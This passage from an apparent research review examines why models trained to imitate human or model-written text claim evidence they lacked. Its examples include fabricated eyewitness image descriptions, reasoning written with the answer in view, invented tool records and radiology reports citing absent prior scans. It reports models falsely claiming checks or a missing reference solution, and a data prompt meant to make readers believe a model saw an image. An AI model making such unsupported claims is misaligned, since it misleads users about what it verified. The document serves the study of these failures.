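LLaVA's data has two faults that are easy to confuse. Some details, such as the rear wheel, had no support in the captions. Every sample is also written as if its author had seen the image, which is false even when every detail is true. Without the wheel, the garage description would still read as an eyewitness account, though the model that wrote it had no access to the image.

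In *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation*, Cha, Lee and colleagues (2024) again had a text-only GPT model write from COCO captions, but told it to use nothing beyond them. They still filtered out phrases like "according to the caption". They then trained separate copies of the same vision model on their data and on LLaVA's, and asked each copy what objects were in a set of pictures. The copy trained on LLaVA's data named at least one object that was not there in 76% of its answers, compared with 9% for the copy trained on the caption-only data.

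Answer length explains part of this gap. Answers in LLaVA's data average 60.7 words, compared with 5.4 in the new data, and a model that learns to write long answers has more chances to say something false. But length does not explain all of it, because the model trained on short answers also found more of the objects that were in the pictures (32% compared with 21%).

Cha and colleagues therefore got far fewer false objects from a model that, like LLaVA's, couldn't see the images and was just as careful to write as if it could. HalluciDoctor's cleaning also removed wrong details but left the text written as if by someone looking at the image. Both experiments give good evidence that unsupported details in training data cause false details in a model's output, but neither tests the effect of writing as if the author could see.

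To test it, researchers would need two datasets with the same facts, one written as "I can see a red hydrant" and the other as "the captions mention a red hydrant". They would also need to test the models without the image, because the claim to see is true when an image is present. None of these papers reports such an experiment.

### Vision data in 2025 and 2026

Many models now read pictures well, so developers no longer need a text-only author. But the method came back in 2025 because developers wanted vision models to reason like DeepSeek-R1, an open, text-only model known for long step-by-step reasoning.

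In *Vision-R1* (2025), a vision model receives a picture, a question and the correct answer, drafts some reasoning, and uses that draft to write a detailed description of the picture. DeepSeek-R1, which cannot process images, reads the description and reasons to an answer. The developers keep the reasoning if the answer is right, "replace some words for semantic coherence", and train a vision model on the result. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) uses much the same pipeline to produce data for reducing hallucination when models read text in images.

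*From Narrow to Panoramic Vision* (2026) contains the most explicit instructions. Its prompt directs a model to rewrite reasoning that was based on a text description of an image, so that readers are "unable to detect" the rewrite and "believe the model directly observes" the image. The model must change only the style and keep every step of the reasoning. The texts before and after rewriting therefore differ only in stance, so they would suit the missing experiment well.

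Some current vision data is therefore still made in LLaVA's way, but by no means all of it. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) compared Vision-R1's data and a similar set with text-only reasoning problems. Training first on the text-only problems gave better results, even on visual tasks, so the first stage used only those. *Molmo2* (2026), on a family of open vision models, labels their data "no distillation", which normally means that it was not copied from another model's output. None of these papers covers the training data of the leading commercial models, so they don't show what share of current vision data comes from an author without the picture.

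### First-person stories written to order

Language models also write about experiences. Cosmopedia, a public dataset that Hugging Face released in 2024, contains millions of model-written textbooks, blog posts and stories. Some of the prompts were for stories in the style of posts on Reddit or other forums, where people mostly write about things that happened to them.

In a small example of this from Liu and colleagues, a user shows LLaVA a photograph of a pier on a lake and asks for a travel blog post about "my trip to this place", with possible anecdotes. LLaVA writes in the first person about standing on the pier, watching a family of birds and going fishing. The user had not mentioned any fish, but the post says "I was thrilled to land a sizeable catch".

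The user asked for anecdotes and knows which ones are made up, so this is no more dishonest than the role-play in Persona-Chat. It becomes a problem if the post ends up in a training set without the request, because it then looks like any other travel blog. A model trained to predict it learns to report a catch from a fishing trip that never happened, just as it would from Ben's post. Keeping the request beside the text would at least show that the story was invented on request. It is unclear how much the omission matters in practice, because pretraining text already includes a lot of human fiction and memoir.

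### Reasoning written with the answer in view

Developers often want examples of a model solving a hard problem. One way to get them is to show the model the solution first and have it write out the reasoning. The text reads as if the writer were working towards the answer, when the writer knew it from the start. For a model that later trains on this text, the solution is unshared evidence, like Carla's log.

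Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how much this changes the writing. They chose 100 mathematics problems that a small DeepSeek model usually failed, and had it answer them with varying amounts of help. They express the help as the fall in uncertainty about the right response *y** to a problem *x* once the model also has some extra text *c*:

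*I*(*y**; *c* | *x*) = *H*(*y** | *x*) − *H*(*y** | *x*, *c*)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They also counted ten words that tend to mark doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check". The last column gives the rate per thousand tokens, calculated from their averages.

| What the model had | Correct | Average tokens | Words of doubt | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
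| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Problem and final write-up | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Problem and an answer written with help | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Problem and full worked solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

When given the full solution, the model used about a twentieth as many words expressing doubt. Most of that drop came from writing less, but the rate of such words also fell to a third of its previous level.

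Next, Kim and colleagues trained two copies of the model, one on 800 correct answers written without help and the other on 800 written with the solution in view. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the original model scored 54.8%, the copy trained on unaided answers scored 51.0%, and the copy trained on aided answers scored 20.2%. Both sets of training answers were correct, so false content cannot explain the drop. They conclude that the second copy had learned a confident style that depends on information it no longer has. It stopped expressing doubt and rechecking its work, which it needed to do when solving problems without help.

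Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a stance separately from the facts. But the aided answers were also about six times shorter, so the model may have become less likely to work at length as well as less likely to express doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a related experiment in which five models were trained on 800 of their own correct solutions, with expressions of doubt suppressed. All five did worse on the same competition, which has only 30 problems. One small model's fall from 13.3% to 6.7% therefore amounts to two problems, but the largest model fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, or eleven problems.

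Both studies measure accuracy, not how often a model claims to know or to have verified something when it has not. The effect also depends on the subject, since the same kind of training improved results in chemistry, where the problems were less varied. Developers are looking for ways to keep the benefit without the false confidence. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews several, including one that shows the writing model only the criteria for a good answer, so it has to work out the answer itself.

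### Tool results that no tool returned

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by looking up a customer's order in a database. To train one, developers need transcripts of tool calls and their results. Building a working copy of an airline's booking system is slow, so some developers have a model invent the results.

In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o4-mini, write entire transcripts in one go: the customer's request, the agent's reasoning, the tool call and the tool's reply. In one example of a simulated reply, the agent looks up a customer called nina_cho_7712. The simulating model has no such record, and it writes in its reasoning that other fields "can be filled with plausible data". It then produces an email address, a street address in New York and a date of birth.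 Automatic checks afterwards repaired the formatting and rejected calls to tools that did not exist, but there was no database to check the facts against.

This method turned about 5,000 example transcripts from airline and retail customer service into 90,000, and 76 office tasks into 30,000. On τ²-Bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the open model Qwen3-8B scored 23.8 before training, 35.7 after training on the original transcripts and 49.3 after training on the simulated ones.

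The date of birth is invented evidence, but the agent's part of the transcript may be entirely honest. An agent that accurately reports the record it receives is doing the right thing, whether or not the customer exists. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) defends simulation on these grounds. If an agent is learning to look up the weather in Seattle, it matters little whether it was really raining there, as long as the agent calls the right tool, reads the reply and answers accordingly. Li and colleagues also trained their models to predict only the agent's words, not the tool's, so the models had no direct practice in making up records.

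This defence works only if the agent's words depend on the tool's reply. When one model writes both sides in a single pass, it can have the agent mention a booking date before any tool has supplied it, and the checks that Li and colleagues describe would not catch this. The real system might also have replied that no such customer existed. A simulator that fills every gap with a plausible record gives the agent less practice in saying that a search found nothing. Li and colleagues' simulator could, however, return error messages in a second version of the method, which used reinforcement learning. In that version, o4-mini both simulated the tools and judged whether the agent had succeeded.

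Researchers still widely used simulated tools in 2026. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models trained to imitate computer terminals and other systems so that agents can practise in them. *EnvSimBench* (2026) cites earlier evidence that simulators' predictions become less accurate as more changes depend on one another. For instance, a simulator might later list a cancelled booking as active, and the agent would then make a false report supported by a tool result. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) addresses this by having the simulator consult records of a real system and track what has changed. Across nine environments, the simulator's replies were closer to the real system's, and the agent's actions more often remained valid when replayed there.

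## How imitation copies the claim without the evidence

Forum posts, reviews and synthetic conversations all depend on the evidence their writers had, and a model that imitates them often has less. To work out what the model learns in that case, let *x* be the prompt, *z* the writer's evidence and *a* the text. A writer with both *x* and *z* produces *a* with probability *p*(*a* | *x*, *z*), where the bar means "given". The model receives only *x*, so it has to give each text a single probability, *q*(*a* | *x*), whatever the evidence was.

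Because *q* is the same for every *z*, the average of the usual training penalty, −log *q*(*a* | *x*), depends only on how often each text follows the prompt overall:

*p*(*a* | *x*) = sum over *z* of *p*(*z* | *x*) × *p*(*a* | *x*, *z*)

The average penalty equals the entropy of *p*(*a* | *x*) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far *q* differs from *p*. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two match, so the penalty is lowest when the model learns *p*(*a* | *x*). This distribution is the average of what writers with different evidence would say, weighted by how common each kind of evidence is.

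A model trained to imitate many writers learns an average of what they wrote. If most of them write "I checked the log", the model gives that phrase a high probability. The times they report vary, so the model spreads its probability across them. The text it generates therefore repeats the confident wording, but the time is a guess.

### A thousand posts about the log

Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts answering the question "When did the job finish?", each by a different writer about a different job. 700 writers read the log and reported the time without pasting the log lines, as Carla did. Another 200 never opened the log and made up a time, as Ben did. The last 100 hadn't opened it either, but said so. Each job finished at one of four times, all equally likely, and those who made up a time chose each of the four equally often.

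In 900 of the 1,000 posts, the writer claims to have checked the log, so a perfect imitator makes that claim 90% of the time. The imitator has no log, so its claim is always false. It also picks the time at random, so it is right in a quarter of those cases, or 22.5% of all its texts. By comparison, 83% of the engineers' posts that claimed a check gave the correct time, because all 700 engineers who had read the log were right, and about 50 of those who made up a time were right by luck.

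Admitting ignorance more often would raise the model's training penalty. If we treat each post as either one of four times or "I haven't looked", the perfect imitator's average penalty is about 1.57. A model that wrote "I haven't looked" in half of its posts and split the rest equally among the four times would average 1.94.

If we delete the 200 invented posts, 700 of the remaining 800 claim a check, so the imitator still claims one 87.5% of the time, having learned to do so from honest readers alone.

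The result changes if the prompt shows that the writer had no log. Only 300 of the original posts come from such writers, and 200 of those claim a check anyway, so the imitator claims one 67% of the time. Without the inventors' posts in its training data, it never claims a check in this case. The table adds two other cases and gives "right time" as a percentage of all the model's texts.

| What the prompt shows | Claims a check | Right time | Claims a check, inventors removed | Right time, inventors removed |
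|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the writer's access | 90% | 22.5% | 87.5% | 21.9% |
| The writer had no log | 67% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| The writer read the log, but not what it said | 100% | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| The log itself | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Invented evidence therefore does the most harm when the text indicates what the writer had access to, because then only Ben's posts train the model to claim a check without a log. When the text doesn't indicate this, Carla's posts train nearly the same habit, so removing Ben's has little effect.

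If training examples regularly leave out files that their writers had read, it is also harder for a model to tell whether a writer read a file or invented its contents, because the file is missing from the prompt in both cases. Once a developer puts the missing files back, a file's absence becomes a sign that the writer didn't have it. Until then, removing the examples whose writers invented evidence does not help much.

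These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how common each kind of writer is. They apply only if the model samples in proportion to its probabilities. A model set to always choose the most likely next word would claim a check in every text, even with the inventors removed, unless the prompt ruled it out.

### From navigation to language models

Researchers found this problem in simulated robots before they applied the argument to chatbots. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, studied agents that learn to navigate by copying a teacher with more information, such as a full map. They proved that a student who imitates perfectly learns the teacher's average behaviour across all the situations the student can't tell apart. This is the formula above, with actions in place of texts. They called the difference between teacher and student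 the "imitation gap".

In one of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. The teacher sees the goal and walks straight to it. The student sees only nearby squares. Because the teacher goes left half the time and right half the time, the student learns to step left or right at random until an end comes into view. It would do better to walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there, but the teacher never demonstrates searching because it can always see the goal.

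In another example, imitation leads a student to lose points on average. There are four doors. The safe one needs a code and gives 1 point. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two take away 2 points each. The teacher knows which door gives 2 points and always opens it. A student who cannot know this learns to choose among those three doors at random, for an average of −2/3, and never learns to work out the code for the safe door. "I haven't looked" is a little like the safe door, since engineers who have read the log never need to write it.

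Weihs and colleagues trained agents on the door task by imitation alone, and the agents scored −0.59. The researchers' own method, which used imitation where the student could predict the teacher's action and reward elsewhere, scored 1. They also varied how far the teacher could see in a two-dimensional version of the corridor. Students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher saw no further than they did, and much worse when it saw even slightly further, although the widest gaps did not always give the worst results.

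In *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, Gao (2021) applied the argument to language models. "Behaviour cloning" is the robotics term for training a system to copy demonstrations. Gao pointed out that drawing a text from the average is mathematically the same as guessing the missing evidence and then writing as if one had seen it. People do not ask about what they already know, so a model that copies them learns not to ask either, and guesses instead. A developer could in theory put everything the writer knew into the prompt, but people rely on a lot that nobody writes down, and nothing alerts the developer to an omission.

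Gao also described the reverse case, in which the model has more information than the writer had. If a developer pastes the log above the 100 posts whose writers had not opened it, a model trained on them learns to write "I haven't looked" even when the log is in its context. Gao thought this less dangerous, though it could make a model appear less capable than it is.

The model may also lack a skill the person had, rather than a document. In another of Gao's examples, a model is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it imitates. Both see the same sum, but the model learns to use a calculator only as often as the person did, which is too rarely given its weaker arithmetic. The post contains no experiments. Gao cited the hallucinations of GPT-2 and GPT-3 as instances of the problem, but those have other possible causes.

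John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related argument about facts in a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder. If a model already knows that *Star Wars* is science fiction, training it to say so teaches it to answer from what it knows. But if it has never seen the title of the Han Solo film, training it to answer "Solo" teaches it to answer without knowing. People who write training examples can't see what a model knows, so they can't avoid such cases. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model copies the answers of a larger one that knows more. He also warned that training can teach a model to withhold things it does know.

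The model can learn an unknown fact, such as the title, from training, but with a hidden log, learning when one job finished doesn't help it work out when the next one did. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023), which sets out Schulman's argument in more detail, describes two possible results of training on an unknown fact. The model may memorise the answer, which does no harm, or it may generalise and learn to make up answers to similar questions.

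Not all readers of Goldberg's piece were convinced. One argued that training which adjusts the whole model would teach it facts it lacked, as pretraining does. Another cited OpenAI's InstructGPT results, in which models trained only on demonstrations hallucinated less than models also trained with reinforcement learning. A third reader replied that this held only for the largest model. Theory alone can't settle how much a model memorises and how much it generalises, but Kang and colleagues later found that models fine-tuned on unfamiliar facts tend to answer unfamiliar questions with a "blind guess" that fits their training answers.

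### A reference solution that was not there

More direct evidence now comes from self-distillation, in which one model is both student and teacher. The student answers a question. The teacher, which is the same model with a worked solution in its prompt, gives probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. More than two hundred works had used or studied the approach by August 2026, according to *One Symptom, Three Levers*.

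*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same average for this method. It also proves that training cannot remove all of the mismatch between student and teacher. The part that remains equals the information the hidden solution carries about the teacher's next token. In the forum, the equivalent part is about 1.10 of the perfect imitator's penalty of 1.57, and it comes from not seeing what the writers saw. The other 0.47 comes from the arbitrary choices of writers without a log, which nobody could predict.

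They then trained a vision model this way. Its answer to one question included the claim that "the reference solution says 'No', which contradicts my calculation", although its prompt contained no solution. References to missing solutions became more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 20 and then fell. The mismatch between the model and its teacher dropped briefly and then stalled, but it fell steadily when the researchers used a separate teacher with no extra information.

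A teacher that can see a reference solution sometimes mentions it, so the average over solutions includes the mention. This averaging explains why the phrase appears at all, but not why the problem kept growing. Yang and colleagues attribute the growth to individual training steps, each of which pulls the student towards one particular solution. The pulls cancel out on average, but the researchers argue that the model still picks up accidental links between questions and solutions along the way.

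### When a model takes its own claim as evidence

Once a model has written "I checked the log", those words become part of its own prompt. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses what happens next, using an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices learns that each box is chosen half the time and that whoever opens a box finds the prize.

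Both are true of the expert. But if the model chooses, it picks a box at random and still predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, though the real chance is one half. It treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, which would be reasonable only if the chooser knew the location. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The same thing happens on the forum. In 225 posts, the writer claims to have checked and gives 14:02. In 175 of them the writer read that time in the log, and about 12 of the 50 invented ones are right by luck, so 14:02 is correct in 83% of the posts. After writing the sentence itself, a perfect imitator would see an 83% chance that someone else would confirm 14:02, and might then assure the user that a report due at 14:05 went out on time. The real probability is 25%. Deleting the invented posts would make this particular error worse, raising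 the 83% to 100%, because every remaining claim of a check would be true.

The remedy is to treat the model's own output as an intervention, meaning something that can have effects but is not evidence about what was already the case. In the box example this restores the correct prediction:

*P*(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

The "do" marks an action the model took without knowing where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues tested the difference on a simulated gambling machine with five levers, where the first paid best. An imitator that treated its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong lever in two of three 20-round runs. When it treated its choices as interventions, it ended up mostly choosing the best lever in all three. To teach a model this distinction, an expert has to say what they would have done at each point the model reaches. Recordings of experts are not generally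 enough. The problem shrinks when the prompt contains the relevant evidence, because a model that can read 14:02 in a log does not need to infer it from its own words.

Language models build on their own errors. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) collected questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with a false claim. When asked about the claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models could recognise many of the claims as false, but still made them after committing to an answer.

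Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in the record of their earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurately the models updated the total at turn 100, even though the researchers did not count inherited errors against them. Larger models were no more resistant, but models that reasoned before answering were unaffected. A record full of mistakes looks like the work of a careless writer, so the affected models may have been imitating that carelessness rather than showing self-delusion in Ortega and colleagues' sense.

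*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that in long factual answers, a claim that followed an unsupported one was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest model, and 1.71 times in one with 8 billion parameters. The larger model still made fewer unsupported claims overall. Hard topics could produce the same pattern, so Chakrabarti also used a stronger model to steer word choice after an answer started to go wrong. That cut later unsupported claims by 35–74% across six models. This is good evidence that unsupported claims help cause later ones, although it is hard to rule out that the stronger model's knowledge also helped.

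### Whether a model can tell who is writing

The averaging argument assumes that the prompt reveals little about the writer. Real text often reveals more, and a large model may use it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its writers believe one set of statements, some believe another, and the rest believe both, even where the two conflict. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no labels for the writers. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of writer from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. Starting the network in the average state for one type made it produce statements matching that type's beliefs 89% of the time.

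A model that can infer things about the writer from context averages only over writers who fit that context. A long hotel review may reveal something about its author, and a forum thread may show that Ben was out of the office. Removing invented posts works best when the model can infer from such clues that the writer had no log.

But the same skill can make matters worse. If the context suggests a careful engineer who always reads the log, the imitator claims a check 100% of the time instead of 90%, and the times it reports are still guesses, because knowing what kind of person is writing does not reveal what that person saw. The model's own words can also determine whether it writes as someone who checked. Andreas notes that a model does not begin with a commitment to any set of beliefs, and that information about the speaker enters as it samples each token. Once it has sampled "I checked",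 it continues as someone who did.

### Whether a model can use its own ignorance

The perfect imitator represents its own ignorance, in a sense, because it gives each of the four times the same probability. But its text doesn't express that ignorance, as another model's might, and still reads "I checked the log and the job finished at 14:02".

Imitation gives a model little reason to connect its own uncertainty with admitting ignorance. Suppose it trains on 1,000 posts about the time, and 700 of the writers knew the time. The model is equally uncertain about the time in all 1,000, so its uncertainty doesn't help it predict which writers will say "I haven't looked". A model can have internal signals of ignorance that don't affect what it says. Those signals help it imitate writers when both tend to be ignorant of the same things, such as next week's lottery numbers, because people admit ignorance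 there too. Confabulation should therefore be most common on questions that writers could answer and the model cannot.

Later training can teach a model to match its confidence to its knowledge, which imitation does not do. Schulman proposed using demonstrations to teach a model how to express doubt, then reinforcement learning to teach it when to express it. Gao also expected reward to favour calibration, because overconfidence loses points, but warned that a model may learn to exploit flaws in the reward instead.

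Chakrabarti's results suggest that a model would need to respond to its uncertainty early. In the Qwen3 models, uncertainty about the next token rose at the first unsupported claim and then fell by half within one token. A standard detector, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored later unsupported claims 28–34% lower than the first.

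## Training on reports whose writers saw more than the model

It is hard to trace a chatbot's false claim back to its training text, because nobody knows how many of the people who wrote "I checked" online had checked. Medical records make this easier, because when a radiologist writes that a patient's heart is "unchanged", there was an earlier scan, and researchers know whether their model received it. They can delete the comparison from the training reports, or add the earlier scan, and see what the retrained model writes.

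### Earlier scans that the model never received

Radiologists usually compare a chest X-ray with the patient's previous ones. Many models that write X-ray reports learn from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 images with their reports. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, listed 18 words that tend to signal a comparison, such as "unchanged", "stable" and "prior". At least one of them appeared in 76.3% of the reports. The true share of reports with a comparison is somewhat lower, because "change" also occurs in phrases like "emphysematous changes", which describe lung damage without comparing images.

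For a model that trains on one image at a time, the earlier scans are unshared evidence, like Carla's log.

In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) measured how often RadTex, a model that writes a report from a single X-ray, referred to an earlier examination. After ordinary training, 43.0% of its reports did. The researchers found these references with a simple text search, then used the same search to delete matching sentences from the training reports and trained the model again from the start. The references fell by 99.8%. A clinical accuracy score, based on which conditions each report mentions, fell by 4.0%, perhaps because some deleted sentences also contained a diagnosis. For example, deleting a sentence that says fluid has increased since the last scan also removes the finding that there is fluid.

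The 99.8% figure overstates the result, because Quigley and colleagues used the same search for both deleting and counting. They describe removing sentences that contained "prior" or "compar", a search that would miss "stable". The final model had almost stopped using the deleted phrases, but it still made comparisons in other words. Their sample of its writing includes "Mediastinal contours are stable in appearance", although the model had no earlier image to compare.

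Ramesh and colleagues edited the reports more finely. They removed the comparisons from 103 reports by hand and used the edited reports to train a small model that marks each word to keep or remove. The model cut the number of comparison words in the whole collection from 259,376 to 82,074, though it left some fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." They then retrained an existing report system on the edited collection and called the result CXR-ReDonE. Its scores for similarity to expert-edited reports rose slightly, for example from 0.2292 to 0.2351 on one measure of meaning.

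The CXR-ReDonE result is weaker evidence about imitation than the RadTex result. CXR-ReDonE picks existing reports or sentences that best match the image rather than composing new ones, so cleaning the collection directly changes what it can pick. Medical annotators had also removed the comparisons from the test reports, which favours any system that makes fewer of them.

### Whether cleaner examples are enough

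Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, started with a vision model that had already learned from MIMIC-CXR. They had GPT-4 edit 19,806 reports to remove comparisons while keeping any other information, so that "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". One copy of the model then learned to imitate the edited reports. Three other copies learned from both versions of each report, through a method called direct preference optimisation. For an image and its accompanying notes *x*, an edited report *y*₁ and the original report *y*₀, the penalty is

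−log σ( β × [ log( π(*y*₁ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₁ | *x*) ) − log( π(*y*₀ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₀ | *x*) ) ] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the starting model. The constant β sets the strength of the effect, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty falls when the edited report becomes more likely relative to the original, so this training directly discourages the model from making the comparison. Training by imitation only shows the model text without the comparison. The three copies differed in how much weight the researchers gave to lines that were the same in both versions.

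| Training | Lines with a comparison, per report | Reports with a comparison | Reports with a serious error, expert check of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.34 | 51.6% | 64% |
| Imitation of edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 61% |
| Preference, full weight on shared lines | 0.42 | 27.4% | 64% |
| Preference, half weight | 0.28 | 20.9% | 85% |
| Preference, no weight | 0.39 | 25.2% | 70% |

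Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone cannot stop the false comparisons. That would contradict the RadTex result, but incomplete cleaning seems to be a simpler explanation. GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the comparisons, and the researchers had chosen reports that were likely to contain them. By their keyword count, the edited reports still had 23,169 lines with a comparison, or 1.17 per report. The model trained on those reports produced 1.28 per report, which is roughly the rate in its examples, as we would expect from the averaging argument in the previous section. The experiment therefore shows that partial cleaning does little, but it doesn't test thorough cleaning.

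Preference training worked much better on the same imperfect edits because it used the differences between the two versions. The copy with the fewest comparisons also made the most serious errors, but the gap between 64% and 85% is only seven of the 33 reports.

The prompts in this study sometimes included the section of the report that lists earlier examinations. The model could then tell that an earlier scan existed but not what it showed. Mentioning the scan would be reasonable, but saying that the heart had not changed would still be a guess.

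### Supplying the earlier scans

In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) left the comparisons in the training reports and gave the model what the radiologists had used. They trained two copies of MedGemma, a medical vision model with 4 billion parameters. One copy received a single image per report. The other also received up to two earlier examinations with their reports, other views of the chest, the reason for the scan and the imaging technique. If the collection had no earlier examinations for a patient, the prompt left them out.

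The researchers then tested both copies without the extra material and measured the share of reports that contained any of 33 comparison terms. In the section that lists findings, the share was 22.9% for the first copy and 10.7% for the second. In the section that gives the overall impression, it was 43.8% for the first and 25.8% for the second.

This fits the forum example, where restoring the missing logs makes the absence of a log a sign that the writer had none. The second copy had seen many comparisons alongside an earlier scan, and fewer without one. Some false comparisons probably remained because the collection is incomplete. A radiologist may have compared the image with a scan from another hospital, or with one older than the two the model received. The word count also includes some uses of words like "new" and "developing" that make no comparison with an earlier scan.

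Unlike deletion, this method preserves a useful skill. Without the extra material, the second copy scored close to the first on clinical accuracy on the main test sets (40.6 against 40.2 for findings, and 51.6 against 52.7 for impressions). With the material, its scores rose to 43.4 and 57.1. But Kang and colleagues added several kinds of information at once, so the earlier scans may not be the only cause of the drop in false comparisons.

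### Replies that go beyond the source

In Wizard of Wikipedia, a public set of conversations, one crowdworker receives a short extract from Wikipedia and uses it to tell another about a topic. A model trained on these conversations receives the same extract, but not the worker's memories, opinions or outside knowledge.

*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) reports that two linguists compared 200 of the workers' replies with their extracts. The extract gave no support for 19.7% of the replies and only partial support for another 42.3%, so 62.0% lacked full support. When crowdworkers judged 4,000 replies, the figure was 74.4%. The standard was strict, since even true statements and opinions counted as unsupported if they were not in the extract.

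Of the unsupported replies, 50.9% were personal disclosure, meaning the speaker's own feelings, opinions or experiences. The share was higher in two similar datasets, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat. Dziri and colleagues point out that the workers had little reason to stick to the extract. Some ignored it, some drew on what they already knew, and some took on a fictional persona. The data therefore mixes unshared evidence with invented evidence, and the labels do not separate them.

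The researchers then trained three models on each dataset. GPT-2 is a general language model from 2019. DoHA processes the source text separately from the conversation. CTRL is a version of GPT-2 with special tokens that steer it towards objective replies supported by the source. The same linguists judged 200 replies from each model on each dataset. The table gives the percentage of replies that were wholly or partly unsupported.

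| Who wrote the replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

A perfect imitator would match the human rate, so imitation alone does not explain why GPT-2 exceeded it by 15 to 19 points. Its share of wholly unsupported replies rose even more on Wizard of Wikipedia, from 19.7% to 66.0%. DoHA's increase on that dataset could be due to chance, given the sample sizes.

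Dziri and colleagues suggest several reasons for the increase but did not test them. A model builds on its own earlier words, so one departure from the source can lead to another. The training penalty also forces it to give some probability to every example, including bad ones. When the model writes, random sampling may pick an unsupported reply even if a supported one is more likely. The model may also carry over patterns from its pretraining on internet text. They also remark that unsupported replies seem easier to learn than supported ones. This makes sense, because "I love that band" fits many conversations, while a supported reply requires the model to read the extract.

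CTRL's 36.0% came with a drawback: on Wizard of Wikipedia, 42.0% of its replies agreed with the extract but did not fit the conversation, often because CTRL had copied the extract. Among the human replies, the figure was 8.5%.

Editing the replies themselves seems to avoid this problem. *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of Wizard of Wikipedia in which editors removed unsupported content from replies. The benefits of training on it carried over to CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, and human judges found the resulting models more cooperative and engaging.

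### Experiences that no machine could have had

A developer can give a model an earlier X-ray or a longer extract, but can't give it human experiences such as a childhood. Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, estimated how much conversational data depends on such experiences. They showed crowdworkers short exchanges from nine sources and asked whether a machine could truthfully have given the reply. One of their examples of a reply that a machine could not truthfully give is "That movie made me cry." Some workers imagined a chatbot from 2027 and others a futuristic humanoid robot, but this made surprisingly little difference to their answers.

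By majority vote, about half of the sentences in the Persona-Chat personas were judged impossible for a machine. The same was true of about 30% of the replies in a later dataset where workers played personas over several sessions, 20% of those from Reddit and 14% of those from Wizard of Wikipedia. Nearly all the replies from conversations about tasks such as booking were judged possible. The study also included replies by Blender, a chatbot trained on a mix of data much like the Reddit, persona and Wikipedia sets, and about a third of these were judged impossible.

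In a further test, researchers told GPT-3 in its prompt that it was an AI assistant, then had it respond to remarks that had often drawn impossible replies from people. About 17% of its responses were still impossible, with a 90% interval of 8% to 25%.

These ratings are people's opinions about machines, and they are noisy. Only 47% of the completed surveys passed the quality checks, and many workers could not clearly explain their low ratings. The differences between sources are still large enough to matter to a developer choosing training data. Gros and colleagues recommend that people who write example conversations for a chatbot should know that they are playing a machine. Writers would then have a reason to leave out claims like the one about a daughter's favourite pizza, which no later change to the prompt could make true.

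### X-ray questions with the X-rays removed

In *Mirage*, a paper mainly about commercial models that describe images nobody gave them, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) also deliberately trained a model without images. They removed every image from 100,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, then fine-tuned a small, text-only version of Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters) on the questions and answers. They called the result a "super-guesser".

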